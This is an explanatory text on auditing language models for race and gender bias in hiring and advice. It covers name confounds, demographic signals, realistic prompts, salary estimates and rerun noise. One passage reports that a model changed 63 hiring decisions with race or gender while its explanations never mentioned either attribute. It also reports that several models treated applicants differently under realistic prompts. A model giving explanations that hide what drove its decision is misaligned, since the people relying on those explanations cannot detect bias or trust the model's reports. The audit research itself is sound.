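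A name's frequency can also affect the result. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of text as their Black names, to reflect the makeup of the US population. This suits a simulation of real applicants but makes it harder to separate the effect of race from the effect of familiarity. Abdullah X included rare surnames to check for this problem. Compared with giving no name, Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants 3.3 points lower with a common surname and 5.8 points lower with a rare one.

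Adding a name to a résumé can change its score even when the race the name suggests makes no difference. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names. One Claude model scored two of the résumés higher when they had a name, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or White. A Gemini model scored another résumé lower with names from any of the three groups. An auditor who compared only Black names with nameless résumés could mistake such an effect for racial bias.

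Keita and colleagues list token length as another possible influence. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and uncommon names are often split into more of them. Auditors can reduce these influences by matching the name lists on age, frequency, token length and perceived class. If they can't match the groups closely, they can include these features in a regression, though this works poorly when a feature almost perfectly separates the groups.

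### Other signals of the same group

Real applicants and users reveal their identity in other ways, which may produce different gaps. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four signals of identity in 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice: first names, explicit descriptions such as "Black male", earlier conversations with users from each group, and African American English. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2.

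For each prompt, the researchers measured how much each signal changed the answer compared with no signal, then correlated these changes across prompts. Different lists of Black names produced almost identical changes, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and explicit descriptions, 0.7 between earlier conversations and the other signals, and 0.49 between dialect and the others.

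The way a prompt signalled the user's group also affected the answers more than the group itself did. Black and White versions of the same signal had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.66 for different signals of the same group. Part of this is expected, because adding an earlier conversation changes the prompt's length and topic regardless of the user's group.

The direction of the gap between groups was unstable too. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals gave opposite race gaps with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same was true of gender. A single signal disagreed with the majority direction for its combination in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, so these figures measure disagreement between signals rather than error.

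The models often did not infer the user's race from a name. GPT-5.2 inferred that the user was Black for 9% to 36% of Black names, depending on the list, but for 99% of explicit descriptions. A small gap in a test that uses names may therefore mean that the model did not infer race. By contrast, OLMo2-7B never inferred that users of African American English were Black, yet it answered them differently from users of standard English. It may have responded to the grammar alone, which would still disadvantage people who write that way.

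These results concern advice rather than hiring, so they don't show how often the gap in a hiring audit would change direction, but they do show that agreement between two lists of names is weak evidence that other signals of race would give the same result.

### Adding realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, kept the name-based design but made the hiring prompts more realistic. They used real résumés from the information technology sector and told the models in every test not to discriminate. With the simple prompts, the four open models they tested had race gaps below about 2 percentage points. The realistic prompts added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, taken from its careers page.

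With Meta's description, Mistral Small 24B's race gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. When the models had to explain their reasoning first, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.)

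Whenever a gap appeared, it favored Black applicants over White ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's statements about diversity, which they had suspected were the cause.

Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the race or gender signal changed, but none of its explanations mentioned either attribute, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

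A change in the acceptance rate could account for part of the difference between simple and realistic prompts. Suppose a White applicant's odds of acceptance are always two thirds of a Black applicant's. If the model accepts 95% of Black applicants, it accepts 92.7% of White applicants, a gap of 2.3 points. If a stricter prompt lowers the rate for Black applicants to 50%, the rate for White applicants falls to 40% and the gap grows to 10 points, although the odds ratio is the same. A change in the acceptance rate can't reverse the gap if the odds ratio stays the same. In the running example, gaps also depended on the stated qualifications. Auditors who compare prompts should therefore report acceptance rates as well as gaps.

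### Interviews, salaries and recommendations

The result also depends on what the auditor asks the model to produce. In Keita and colleagues' study, salary estimates favored the male version of a résumé by 0.98% to 2.82% in all ten combinations of model and persona (a regular recruiter or a senior HR expert).

Keita and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' results. GPT-4o-mini accepted women 1.85 percentage points more often than men in Gao and colleagues' audit, but in Keita and colleagues' audit, in the role of a regular recruiter, it estimated salaries $899 higher for men. However, Keita and colleagues changed the wording as well as the name, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions.

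Keita and colleagues separated the two influences by combining male and female names, titles and pronouns with both kinds of wording on 300 résumés. With the wording held fixed, GPT-4o-mini's salary estimates as a regular recruiter were $329 lower for men, with an interval from $690 lower to $20 higher. The male-coded wording raised its estimates by about 1%. The men's higher salary estimates therefore came from the wording, so the audits do not conflict.

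DeepSeek's results are harder to reconcile. When acting as a regular recruiter, it gave men pay estimates 1.47% higher even when the wording was the same, but in Gao and colleagues' audit, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted women 2.12 percentage points more often. The two audits may have used different versions, or a model may favor women for interviews but expect men to be paid more, as they are in the labor market. Neither audit tests the second explanation.

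The models also recommended jobs and wrote short assessments of the candidates. The recommended jobs differed only slightly by gender, with somewhat more management positions for men. The assessments used more words about warmth for women and more about assertiveness for men, but these differences mostly depended on the wording of the résumé. When only the name, title and pronouns changed, just one of 16 such differences was significant, and it went against the stereotype.

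### Bare or realistic prompts?

The main argument for a bare prompt is that it isolates the effect of the name, which is why the running example has no résumé. A result from one company's detailed prompt may not apply to another's. Bare prompts are also easier to repeat on new models, which makes them useful for tracking changes over time.

The main argument for testing with realistic prompts is that employers use them. The models that Karvonen and Marks tested would have passed a simple audit and then treated applicants differently under a more realistic prompt. To find out whether a particular tool discriminates, an employer has to test it with the instructions, company information and type of output that the tool uses.

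An auditor can add realistic context and still isolate the effect of the name. Karvonen and Marks added the same company description for every group, so the description couldn't by itself favor one group. It is difficult to isolate the group signal when the signal itself is realistic, because it can change other things about the application. Translating an application into another dialect also changes its grammar, and adding membership in a Black professional association may change how qualified the applicant appears.

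For hiring, it therefore makes sense to change only the name within each comparison, but repeat the comparison with many résumés and realistic prompts. Auditors can then estimate how much the gap varies between prompts, as they can between roles. Other signals need their own tests, reported separately.

### Noise or a different question?

As with gaps in different roles, an auditor should test whether the gaps from two audits or models differ before explaining why. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash's race gap is significant and GPT-oss-120b's is not, but the difference between the two gaps is 0.21 points, with a standard error of about 0.29, which is not significant.

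The same check supports only part of the trend that Gao and colleagues describe for OpenAI's models. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini, the race gap changes by about 13 standard errors. From GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini, the gaps move toward zero, by about 12 standard errors for gender but only about two for race. These figures treat the models' errors as independent and ignore repeated names, so the later change for race is especially uncertain.

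An auditor should also measure how often the model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. GPT-oss-120b made different decisions in 2,803 of its 24,024 Black-White pairs, or 11.7%, but the differences went almost equally in both directions. Without repeated runs of identical prompts, we can't tell how many of these differences the names caused. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a clinical AI agent that changed 8.7% of its decisions when the prompt stayed the same.

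*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) compares nearly a million résumé summaries. Two summaries of the same résumé shared slightly fewer words when the name changed than when the researchers reran the prompt unchanged, so names had a small effect beyond noise. The paper distinguishes a consistent advantage for one group from "symmetric instability", where a name can help or harm an individual applicant without favoring any group on average. Comparing group acceptance rates can't detect symmetric instability.

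If neither chance nor rerun noise explains a disagreement, the next step is to change one feature of the audit at a time, using the same applications and models. Young and Matthews did something similar with 24 configurations of 17 models that assessed patients in pain. None of their 1,386 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the data couldn't exclude moderate gaps in opioid decisions. For the same White male reference patient, the share of responses recommending a high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across configurations. Young and Matthews recommend auditing each configuration that will be used in practice, because a result for one may not apply to another, even when both use the same model.
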